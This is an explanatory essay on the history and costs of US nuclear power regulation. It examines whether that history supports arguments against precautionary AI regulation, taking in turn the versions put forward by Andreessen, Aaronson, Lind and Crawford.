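# Nuclear power as a warning against AI regulation: the argument and the evidence

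## What happened to nuclear power, and what is the argument about AI?

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat released when uranium atoms split. American utilities ordered them in large numbers in the 1960s and early 1970s, then stopped, and cancelled many of the plants they had on order. Historians and energy economists have argued about why ever since. Opponents of strict rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that safety regulators stifled nuclear power and did far more harm than they prevented, and they expect cautious AI rules to have the same result.

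### The boom and the stall

Commercial nuclear power in the United States began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which first let private companies build reactors. Utilities held back at first because the technology was unproven and expensive. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the government's Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter". In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the official historians Walker and Wellock (2010) call this a flight of fancy that neither his agency nor the industry shared.

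The boom in reactor orders began with General Electric's 1963 offer to build a New Jersey utility a complete plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the deal but hoped it would attract customers. Westinghouse followed with similar offers, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them before they ended the practice. The offers did attract customers. By Walker and Wellock's count, utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968, and in 1967 and 1968 reactors made up almost half of all the generating capacity they ordered. Most of the new designs ran from 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience extended only to about 200. Any comparison of later reactor costs with these early prices therefore has to account for the fact that the prices were set below cost, for plants larger than any yet operated.

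In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants might provide up to half of US generating capacity by 2000, but they fell far short. Orders surged again in the early 1970s but dried up from the middle of the decade, and utilities cancelled dozens of plants, some of them half built.

On March 28, 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, without a major release of dangerous radiation. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material over much of Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. Between Chernobyl and Fukushima, Americans expected a "nuclear renaissance". According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), Congress raised the nuclear regulator's budget by two-thirds to handle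 the applications, and the agency shrank again when the renaissance did not happen.

Nuclear power's growth stalled, but the existing plants kept running. The United States had 94 operating reactors in June 2025, with about a quarter of the world's nuclear capacity, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. remains atop global nuclear sector in 2025* (2025). Nuclear power supplied about 18 percent of the country's electricity in 2025, compared with 17 percent from coal and 41 percent from natural gas, according to preliminary figures from the EIA, the federal government's energy statistics agency. The worldwide share is about half that. *Review of nuclear energy*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts it at 9 percent for 2024, down from around 17 percent in the mid-1990s. WISE International (2025), a group critical of nuclear power, gives nearly identical numbers, and the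 International Energy Agency's estimate, reported by Balkan Green Energy News, is just under 10 percent. Nuclear output is at a record high, but its share fell because the world's electricity use grew faster.

### Who regulated, and how

Congress set up the AEC in 1946 and in 1954 made it responsible for making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. AEC officials worried early on about regulating too heavily. In 1955, before there was much of a civilian nuclear industry, commissioner Willard Libby warned that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

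During the 1960s a growing number of critics made the opposite complaint, that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment were too weak, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the same agency should not both promote and regulate it. On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and its two successors opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). One was the NRC, which still regulates nuclear power. The other took on energy research and later became part of the Department of Energy.

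A utility needed two approvals to run a reactor. It first applied for a construction permit, with a safety analysis of the proposed plant. The design did not have to be final, because the AEC asked only for "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk. Once the plant was built, the utility needed an operating licence, which the agency granted if it found that the plant fully met the safety requirements. The agency chose this arrangement because reactor technology was too new to settle every question in advance, and waiting would have delayed the program.

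The AEC stretched this two-stage licensing process in an early case. In 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a more experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they lacked the information to say it could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit anyway, adding the word "conditional" to it and leaving open safety questions for the second stage.

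Under the two-step process, a utility could spend years, and most of the money, on construction before it knew on what terms it could run the plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes an alternative that the NRC added in 1989, a combined licence that covers construction and operation. Almost all the American reactors now running went through the older process.

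The permit process also slowed during the boom. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive likened the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Part of the delay came from harder safety questions about bigger reactors, and part from a shortage of qualified reviewers, which a government can fix without loosening safety rules.

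### Four terms

Much of the argument over nuclear regulation is about how dangerous small doses of radiation are. The *linear no-threshold model* (LNT) is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Under LNT, extra cancers = k × dose per person × number of people, where k is a constant that researchers estimate mostly from people who received high doses. The unit of dose is the rem, which accounts for the biological effect of different kinds of radiation. For example, 10 rem to each of 1,000 people would cause as many cancers as 0.1 rem to each of 100,000.

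That multiplication can produce alarming totals. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that if everyone in the United States received the dose the rules permitted for the population, 17,000 more people a year would get cancer. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC answered that they had extrapolated from high doses, and that the whole nation could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC on the size of the risk. Nobody could settle the matter by counting cases, and that is still very hard. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a small increase is hard to detect, as the Columbia University researcher David Brenner explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

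The *ALARA* rule requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", below the legal limit where practicable. Suppose a repair job would give a worker 2 rem in a year, when the limit is 5. The job is legal, but the operator must still ask whether more shielding or a shorter shift could reduce the dose at reasonable expense. As Pappas (2026) notes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, the rule rests on LNT. If every dose carries some risk, as LNT assumes, every reduction is worth something.

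ALARA's weakness is the word "reasonably". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit and a second rule that motorists must drive as slowly as they reasonably can. The AEC took a similar approach in its reply to Gofman and Tamplin. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of what they allowed in gases, yet in 1971 the agency proposed to cut the permissible releases by a factor of about 100. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA while keeping LNT and the existing dose limits, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

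A *backfit* is a change that the regulator requires to a plant it has already approved. One example comes from the 1971 dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system is supposed to flood the core before it melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this on a small, electrically heated model. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive. But within months the AEC issued new cooling criteria for its licensees. To meet them, some utilities would have to run their plants at lower temperatures, and so at lower power, than they had planned.

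The last term, *overnight cost*, is what a plant would cost if its builders finished it in a single night, so it excludes interest during construction. If a plant needs $5 billion of labour, materials and engineering, and the owner borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year at 8 percent interest, the debt when the plant opens is about $5.9 billion after five years of construction and about $7.2 billion after ten. The overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases. Delay usually raises the overnight cost too, because crews and supervisors stay on the payroll, but a study of overnight costs alone leaves out the added interest. This omission matters if regulators are accused of slowing construction.

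### The argument and the replies to it

With the history in place, the argument about AI fits into four lines:

1. Strict safety regulation was the main reason nuclear construction stalled (the causal claim).
2. The stall cost more in lives, pollution and wealth than the regulation saved (the loss claim).
3. Precautionary AI regulation would have the same kind of effect (the transfer claim).
4. Therefore, governments should not regulate AI by precaution.

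"Precaution" here means the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which possible serious harm justifies restriction even if the harm is unproven. A weak version lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence, while a strong one bans a product until its maker shows that it is safe. The argument has more force against the strong versions.

The argument needs all three premises. If the causal claim is false, and utilities gave up on reactors because demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive, the world may still have lost a great deal, but the episode is no evidence about the effects of regulation. If regulators did stop the reactors but the loss claim is false, stopping them was not necessarily a mistake. American regulators were right, for example, to keep the sedative thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s, because it caused severe birth defects. Without the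 transfer claim, the first two premises are only about nuclear power and don't support any conclusion about AI.

The transfer claim also combines two predictions, that precautionary rules would stall AI and that the stall would do more harm than it prevented. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. The argument also needs all three of its premises to be true. A reader who thinks each is 70 percent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all three are true at about 34 percent. The conclusion could still be true, since there are other arguments against precautionary AI rules, but this argument would be weaker than any of its premises.

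Critics answer in two ways. Some dispute the history, saying that regulation was only one of several causes of the stall or that the calculations behind the loss claim are wrong. The evidence on these points comes from construction accounts, order books, interest rates, mortality estimates and the experience of other countries. Others accept the history, at least for the sake of argument, but deny that it applies to AI, because either AI's economics or its worst outcomes are unlike a reactor's. An answer to one group does not address the other. For example, better data on the reactors of the 1970s will not persuade someone who objects to the comparison because they think AI could kill everybody.

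People also draw other conclusions from the same history. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) treats the AEC and the NRC as a warning against a single agency for all of AI. It prefers the way governments regulate electricity, with separate rules for houses, toasters and so on. Its argument is about who should regulate, and leaves open how cautious the rules for each use should be. The article also criticises the favours Congress gave to internet companies in the 1990s.

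### Power stations and bombs

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often have the bomb in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past and sorted them into four groups. Three cover the first attempts to control a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, and international institutions and treaties. Their topics include whether governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium, and the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Only the fourth group, which Hatz describes as relatively new and quite optimistic, covers domestic safety regulation. Works in this group tend to treat agencies like the NRC as a model that AI regulators could adapt, while opponents of strict AI rules see the same agency as a warning.

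The comparisons with nuclear weapons and nuclear power support different conclusions because success means something different in each. The spread of weapons is itself the harm, so a treaty that keeps a country from building a bomb has succeeded, and there is no lost benefit to count against it. A power station is useful and its danger is a side effect, so a rule that prevents one from being built also means losing its electricity or burning coal instead. Whatever success non-proliferation has had therefore does not show that the NRC's rules were wise, nor do the stalled reactors show that arms control was a mistake. The two cases are harder to separate with AI, because the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) may both do a company's accounts and help someone attack a computer network.

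## Who makes the comparison, and what exactly do they claim?

Most writers who use nuclear power as a warning against AI regulation agree that regulators badly damaged the nuclear industry, but they draw different lessons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants governments to give up the precautionary principle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the history as a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure about what AI will do. Michael Lind, who writes on politics and economic history, objects to putting a whole technology under one agency, and Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, objects to one way of approving new products. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the others.

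*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, explains why the comparison attracts technology optimists. Governments have often regulated new inventions badly, and "if you squint", a call to head off speculative AI risks looks like the old calls to regulate reactors, which arguably deprived the world of much clean power. Supporters of AI rules cite nuclear power too. A former OpenAI safety lead does so in Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, and so does *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a contributor's article in the Los Angeles Times.

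### Precaution as the enemy

The broadest version comes from Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists ideas that he regards as enemies of progress, including sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He is especially harsh about the precautionary principle, which he says was "invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power". He thinks the failure to build those reactors may be the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Elsewhere he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

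Andreessen linked nuclear power and AI more explicitly soon afterwards, in an interview on James Pethokoukis's podcast. Pethokoukis, who has written a book with a similar message, published the interview as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Andreessen told him that the precautionary principle is the reason America has no all-electric, nuclear-powered grid, and that the same thinking is "every bit as big a mistake for AI".

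In the interview, he borrows a distinction from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat between the effects of a decision that people see and those they don't. He argues that everyone hears about a reactor accident, but not about the man who would have kept his health if a reactor had replaced the coal plant near his house, because nobody knows who he is. In the same way, a faulty AI product will have identifiable victims, while patients who die because they lacked a drug that AI could have discovered will never know that they missed it. He concludes that a regulator who responds to visible harm will restrict too much.

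This is a good account of why officials might err toward caution, but the size of the error has to be measured. Accidents that a safety rule prevented are invisible too, and nobody can name the people a containment building saved. Andreessen also overstates his case when he points to the millions of people who die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned indoors. Most of them live in poor countries and cook without reliable electricity, so more reactors in the United States would have done little for them.

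Andreessen attacks the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he describes to Pethokoukis as the idea that a new technology should not exist unless its makers have proved it harmless. Nobody could have proved that of the car or of fire, so his objection is a serious one against any law that requires such proof. But American nuclear law required only that the AEC have "reasonable assurance" of safety to grant a construction permit, and the AEC approved the Lake Erie breeder despite its own advisers' doubts. To use nuclear power as his example, Andreessen has to show that regulators demanded far more in practice than the law required.

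Andreessen's practical proposal for AI is milder than the manifesto's language. In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), the transcript of a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, he advises governments to leave the technology alone and "regulate the use cases". His example is a medicine designed with AI, which he says should need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) like any other. The FDA keeps a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, which is about as close as American law comes to the strong precautionary principle. Andreessen is not entirely comfortable with the system, since he also worries that professional licensing will keep AI out of medicine and teaching. Still, his advice would leave in place much of the precaution he wanted to abolish in the manifesto.

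Pethokoukis adds that some of the people who opposed nuclear power now want to pause AI, and Andreessen replies that he can predict nearly all of someone's politics from their opinion of nuclear power. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is a counterexample because he agrees that restricting nuclear power was a mistake and still fears what AI may do. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote about nuclear power, is another. Even if the two groups overlapped, people who were wrong about nuclear power could still be right about AI.

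### Did Nixon want 1,000 reactors?

Andreessen rests his case on two pieces of history, and both are shaky.

Legal scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in West German environmental policy of the early 1970s. It was not created to oppose nuclear power. The federal government included it in its 1971 environmental programme, and the clean-air law of 1974 required factories and other plants to take precautions against pollution. In the 1980s West German officials relied on it when they made coal-fired power stations, nuclear power's main competitor, cut their sulphur emissions.

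Andreessen could find some support in an older German law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 let officials license a reactor only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that current science and technology required. Its word for precaution, *Vorsorge*, is the same one used in the German name for the precautionary principle. But parliament passed the law to promote nuclear energy as well as to control it. In 1978, West Germany's constitutional court upheld the law in a challenge to a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar and ruled that citizens had to accept whatever small risk remained after all reasonable precautions. Opponents of nuclear power used precautionary arguments, in Germany and elsewhere, but they did not invent the principle for that purpose.

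The dates also count against the claim that the precautionary principle stopped American reactors. The principle became prominent in international agreements in the late 1980s, more than ten years after American reactor orders had stopped. In its best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But Andreessen told Pethokoukis that people can act on the principle without having heard of it. If so, the origin of the term hardly matters, and he has to show that American regulators acted that way and that their actions stopped the reactors.

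Andreessen also says that President Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, under the name Project Independence. His dates vary between interviews. He told Pethokoukis that the deadline was 1980, and he told Cowen that Nixon made the proposal in 1971.

Nixon announced Project Independence in a televised address on November 7, 1973, a few weeks into the Arab oil embargo. His goal was for the United States to be able to meet its own energy needs by the end of the decade. He asked for faster licensing and construction of nuclear plants, so that bringing one into service would take six years instead of ten. He didn't say how many plants should be built, and 1,000 reactors by 1980 would have been impossible even on his faster schedule. The figure of about 1,000 by 2000 resembles AEC forecasts from the same period, which were estimates of what utilities would choose to build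 if electricity use kept growing as fast as it had since World War II.

Whether the 1,000 plants were a plan or a forecast affects the estimate of what the country lost. If Nixon had a workable plan to build them and regulators blocked it, the country lost some 900 reactors to regulation. The 94 reactors operating in 2025 supplied about 18 percent of American electricity, so a thousand like them would have produced nearly twice as much as the whole country generated from every source. Andreessen imagines a switch to electric cars, which would have used some of that electricity. But without much larger demand, most of those plants would have had no customers, whatever the rules, so a realistic estimate of the loss has to start from a smaller number.

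Andreessen also tells Pethokoukis that Nixon created the NRC, which then approved no new plant for 40 years. Nixon asked Congress to break up the AEC, but he had resigned by the time it acted. The gap between approvals was about 34 years, from 1978 to 2012, when the NRC authorised two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In between, it gave operating licences to dozens of plants that utilities had already begun building. For nearly 30 of those years no utility applied to build a new plant, so the NRC had no new applications to refuse. The causal claim depends partly on whether fear of the regulator kept utilities from applying.

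### Activists who felt sure

Aaronson's version is about how certain the opponents of nuclear power were. He wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, when Microsoft's new chatbot had just declared its love for a newspaper reporter and people were writing to him to say that companies should withdraw such systems or stop improving them. He replied with the example of the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s, which he says he thinks about constantly. He writes that they "weren't saving the human future; they were destroying it." They believed that they were protecting the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and he has never read of one who had any doubts.

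He argues that activists subjected nuclear power to a bureaucracy that kept raising costs, on the reasoning that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. Utilities burned coal and gas instead, he says, which warmed the climate. His claim about costs resembles a common complaint about the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") rule, that a plant could "reasonably" spend any money it saves on reducing radiation doses further.

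Aaronson then qualifies the story. He suggests, only half joking, that the warming may turn out to be all that prevents another ice age, in which case the activists saved civilisation. He does not trust detailed forecasts of a technology's effects, so he declines to endorse anyone's confident account of the coming decades of AI, whether it ends in paradise or extinction. This caution applies to Andreessen as much as to the people who want AI stopped, because anyone who is certain that slowing AI will lead to deaths is also making a confident forecast.

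However, one example is limited evidence about how far to trust people's confidence. Campaigners against leaded petrol were also sure of themselves, and they were right. If Aaronson has the history correct, the anti-nuclear movement shows that sincere and certain people can do great harm by opposing a technology, but not how often they do. The case may better support a different lesson, that people who want to restrict AI should ask what others would use instead and whether it would be worse. In his account, the harm came from the fuel that utilities burned in place of uranium, which an activist worried about meltdowns might never have considered.

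His post concludes only that "until we learn more, we should hold our fire." He based this on what chatbots had done by early 2023, when he knew of no deaths they had caused. He suggests that wonder should outweigh fear until AI does perhaps 0.001 percent of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He can't have meant this as an exact threshold, since road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year and 0.001 percent of that is less than one death. Even a rough threshold, though, means that his advice would change with the facts.

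People often cite the nuclear passage as if it came from Aaronson's next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published a few weeks later. That post makes a different argument but states his position on policy more exactly. He gives the race to build generative AI about a 2 percent chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and about the same chance or higher of playing a central part in saving humanity. Two percent is a large risk, equal on average to 160 million deaths in a world of eight billion people, and he favours going ahead "with extreme caution". Alexander seems right to read Aaronson's nuclear example as an argument against banning AI over lesser harms such as misinformation.

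The conservative radio host Erick Erickson uses the same history with much less restraint. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, he responds to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had compared AI with nuclear weapons and the effort to stop their spread. He cites Three Mile Island, the film *The China Syndrome* and 100 nuclear plants that America never built. These examples concern nuclear power rather than weapons, so they don't answer her comparison.

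Erickson also accuses Anthropic, an AI company that supports regulation, of wanting rules that would hold back its competitors. Andreessen makes a similar charge against large AI companies in general. They may be right, but the accusation fits badly with the nuclear story. If big companies capture their regulator, a few of them should prosper while the rules keep newcomers out. In the nuclear story, rules stopped the whole industry from growing, including General Electric and Westinghouse. Anyone who expects both outcomes for AI needs to explain how the same rules could protect the largest companies and also stop them from growing.

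In an essay quoted by Gruber (2026), Jim Prosser blames "the disasters" for killing nuclear power, rather than activists or regulators. He writes that the industry had talked over the public for two decades and then found it had no trust to draw on, and he advises AI companies to earn that trust early. The dates are a problem for his account too. Reactor orders dried up several years before Three Mile Island, though the accidents may well explain why orders did not recover. If he is right, the danger to AI comes from a serious accident, and rules that prevent one would help the industry.

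### One agency for a whole technology

In an article for The Spectator Australia, Lind argues against a single agency by imagining a government in 1900 that creates a Department of Electricity and tells it to write one code for everything with a wire or a battery in it, from aeroplanes to toys. He thinks the job would have been hopelessly complex, and that separate building codes and product standards worked better. Lind says the AEC was the Department of Electricity for atoms. He reports that many energy analysts blame the slowdown in new plants on the centralised authority of the AEC and the NRC and on the bureaucracy and lawsuits that followed.

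He treats this as only part of the explanation for the decline, and also mentions the accidents, the counterculture's dislike of large industry, the fear of nuclear war and popular mistakes about radiation. Including these makes his account more believable than Andreessen's, but it also weakens the lesson, since a country with several agencies could still have had all of those other problems.

The timing does not support centralisation as an explanation either. Utilities ordered reactors fastest when the AEC was most centralised, with responsibility for weapons, promotion and safety. Orders dried up at about the time Congress broke up the AEC, and its successor, the NRC, had a narrower job. The NRC also licenses radioactive materials in medicine and industry, but for power stations it is already much like the specialised regulators that Lind prefers. A defender of Lind might say that such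 an agency will be too cautious because it is blamed for accidents but not for electricity that is never generated. That worry is reasonable, but it implies that the agency's duties are too narrow, whereas Lind argues that they are too broad.

Lind's argument about the early internet, by contrast, is against special treatment for technology companies. In 1998 Congress temporarily barred states and cities from imposing certain taxes on internet business, on the theory that online companies were too fragile to compete on equal terms. Lind thinks Amazon would have prospered without the help. He is harsher about Uber, which he thinks beat the taxi companies largely by ignoring licensing and labour laws while claiming to be a technology company. He wants AI companies to have no such exemptions, so that AI used by a hospital follows hospital rules and AI used by a trucking company follows the rules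 of the road.

Lind repeated this view in the autumn of 2026, during the debate about whether to slow AI down. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind 2026) argues for relying mainly on existing law, modified as needed, and notes that President Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a former antitrust chief under Joe Biden, had both said that the law already covers dangerous AI. Andreessen's "use cases" are much the same idea. Yet Andreessen also complained to Cowen that the Biden administration's directive on AI encouraged some 15 agencies to claim a share of the subject, and regulating by sector means that many agencies will do the same.

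Lind admits that his case depends on there being no general catastrophe to prevent. He opposes a moratorium on AI development "unless we give credence to apocalyptic fears", which he does not, and he ends by joking that if the machines do unite against humanity, he will have been wrong. The condition matters because, while a building inspector can deal with bad wiring, no inspector of buildings, drugs or trucks would be responsible for a general-purpose model that was dangerous before anyone had put it to a particular use.

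### Approval with no reason to say yes

*A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress in 2023, is addressed to people who share Crawford's enthusiasm for technology. He asks them to stop treating safety as the enemy. Early cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and X-ray technicians worked without shielding until some lost their hands. Engineers learned from such injuries only after they happened. Testing a drug or a self-driving car before its release is an improvement on that, and Crawford counts safety among the achievements of progress. He thinks AI carries real risks even if it never develops goals of its own, because a simple software bug could cause a disaster in a power plant or a financial market.

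Crawford also believes that concern for safety has become an obsession and that it stunted nuclear power. Opponents of an invention have long used safety as an argument. In the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed, a British writer hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford fears a new agency that must review every AI system and demands proof of safety before approving it. He writes that this "could end up like nuclear", with decades of stalled progress. He prefers the US Department of Transportation's approach to self-driving cars, under which companies have continued their research and put vehicles on the road cautiously and gradually.

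Some of his readers thought he had conceded too much. One commenter on The Roots of Progress newsletter objects to "heavy-handed, badly informed regulation that has all but killed nuclear power" and expects the same from Europe's draft AI rules. The commenter argues that officials are writing safety measures too early, before anyone can know which ones a more capable system will need, and that waiting for a guarantee would mean waiting forever. The commenter does not oppose safety measures as such.

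The commenter has a point, since rules written too early may be the wrong ones, but considers only that risk. Rules written late may arrive after companies have committed to a design, a risk utilities also faced under two-stage licensing.

In his reply, Crawford states the nuclear lesson more precisely than the other writers do. He says that much of the work on nuclear safety was very good, and that containment buildings are part of the reason Three Mile Island caused no casualties. He thinks the mistake was making every reactor wait for approval from reviewers who had no reason to weigh the harm of refusal or delay. For AI, he wants effective safety engineering without an agency like the AEC or the NRC.

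Suppose an official has to decide whether to approve a reactor that would prevent 50 deaths a year from coal smoke but has a small chance of an accident. If she approves it and the accident happens, her agency takes the blame. If she asks for another two years of analysis, 100 people die of lung and heart disease, and nobody connects their deaths with her decision. Even a sensible, well-informed official could ask for the analysis. She would decide differently if she were instructed to count the 100 deaths as well as the risk of an accident.

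Crawford's diagnosis still needs testing. Utilities already needed the AEC's approval in 1967, when they bought 31 reactors, so the need for approval can't by itself have ended the boom. He needs evidence that the agencies' demands grew, that the added demands did little for safety, and that an agency with a duty to weigh costs would have resisted them. Engineers and economists can check these claims against construction records.

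### Which claims each version needs

The arguments lean on the causal, loss and transfer claims to different degrees.

| Version | Causal claim | Loss claim | Transfer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen: abandon precaution | Needs it in full | Needs it in full | Needs it for precautionary AI rules of every kind |
| Aaronson: distrust certainty | Needs activists and regulators to have been an important cause | Needs it in full | Needs only that people can be as wrong about AI |
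| Lind: no single agency | Needs centralised authority to have been an important cause | Needs the slowdown to have been a real loss | Needs it for a single AI agency, and assumes no general catastrophe |
| Crawford's commenter: no badly informed rules | Needs it nearly in full | Needs it in full | Needs it for rules written before the risks are understood |
| Crawford: no approval without weighing costs | Needs one-sided approval to have been an important cause | Needs delay to have cost more than it saved | Needs it only for an AI agency of that design |

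If regulation accounted for a third of the rise in reactor costs, and interest rates, weak demand and poor management for the rest, Andreessen would lose his main example, because the reactors might have stalled under lighter rules too. Crawford's argument would be weakened much less, because that third would still be worth saving, and an agency that ignores such costs is badly designed even if other things also went wrong. Aaronson's moral would also hold if the activists' share of the damage was greater than the harm they prevented.

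Any of them would find the loss claim harder to give up. If the missing reactors would have saved few lives, or if the safety rules prevented a serious accident, the regulators may have made a reasonable trade, and AI regulators would have little to avoid repeating. Crawford's general case for safety engineering would still hold, because he also bases it on seat belts, drug trials and X-ray machines.

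## How much of the rise in American reactor costs did regulation cause?

Large reactors completed in the early 1970s typically cost about $170 million each. Plants of the same size completed in 1983 cost an average of $1.7 billion. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 2.2 over the decade, so the real cost went up between four and five times. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who defended nuclear power, gives these figures in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990) and blames regulators for nearly all of the increase apart from inflation. Other researchers also found a very large increase, but they had much more trouble separating its causes.

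### The case against the regulators

Cohen argues convincingly that incompetence, which opponents of nuclear power often blame for the cost increases, does not explain them, because the companies that built the expensive reactors had also built the cheap ones. Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's utility, finished its Dresden plants in 1970 and 1971 for $146 per kilowatt of capacity, and its Byron and Braidwood plants in 1985 to 1987 for $1,880. Duke Power, which had one of the best reputations in the industry, saw its costs rise from $181 to $1,703 per kilowatt over a similar period. Cohen says there were no exceptions, and it is hard to believe that every utility became incompetent at the same time.

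The number of AEC and NRC guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that Pielke cites in *Can America Build Nuclear Again*. Cohen cites a study which found that, between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the materials a plant needed for the same electrical output by 41 percent for steel, 27 percent for concrete, 50 percent for piping and 36 percent for cable. He calls the process "ratcheting" because, in his account, regulators only ever tightened their requirements, even when experience showed that some early ones had been stricter than necessary.

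Construction inflation doesn't explain the increase either. The engineering firm United Engineers and Constructors regularly estimated for the Department of Energy what a power station would cost at current prices, excluding interest. Between 1976 and 1988, its estimates rose by 13.6 percent a year for a typical nuclear plant and 7.7 percent for a coal plant, while general prices rose by 5.7 percent. Coal plants also needed pipe, concrete and welders and had to meet new pollution rules, so most of the difference must have come from something particular to reactors.

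Pielke also cites a 2016 comparison by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. Reactors that were under construction when the Three Mile Island accident occurred in March 1979, and opened afterwards, had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight costs exclude interest, so Pielke attributes the difference to physical rework and redesign. The comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because troubled projects were more likely to be unfinished at the time of the accident, so the later group contains disproportionately many badly delayed plants.

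*It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024), from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, complains that progressive supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation had much effect on costs. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) is more moderate. It calls slow and uncertain approval a "hidden tax" and lists it as one obstacle alongside a lack of standard designs and a shrunken supply industry. The evidence so far is enough to reject the claim that regulation had little effect, but it does not yet show how much of the fourfold increase in costs regulators caused.

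### From a new rule to a larger bill

A new requirement costs most when a plant is already half built. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment because the cables for the main and backup systems ran close together. The NRC later required plants to separate such cables or put fire barriers between them. Engineers could change the drawings if a reactor was still being designed. If it was already under construction, they had to find another route through a crowded building, design new supports and check that they would survive an earthquake, and electricians had to pull out work they had finished.

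Cohen calls changes of this kind "regulatory turbulence", to distinguish them from the ratcheting that makes the next plant more expensive. He reports that crews at some plants chipped out concrete that had already set, and that some builders added equipment no rule required, in anticipation of rules that never came. Supervisors also lost the freedom to fix small problems on the spot. If a pipe got in the way of a valve, a supervisor would once have moved it a few inches. Under the new procedures, he had to ask the engineers at head office, and the pipefitters waited while the engineers ran the change through their vibration and earthquake models.

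Quality paperwork slowed the work further. In the 1960s builders had shown informally that they were following safe practice. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) reports that the NRC's standards became much more specific during the 1970s, down to how crews placed concrete and tested reinforcing bars. The agency also began to station its own inspectors at the sites. If an inspector was busy elsewhere, the crew had to wait. Some builders hired spare inspectors to avoid these delays, which left inspectors idle instead.

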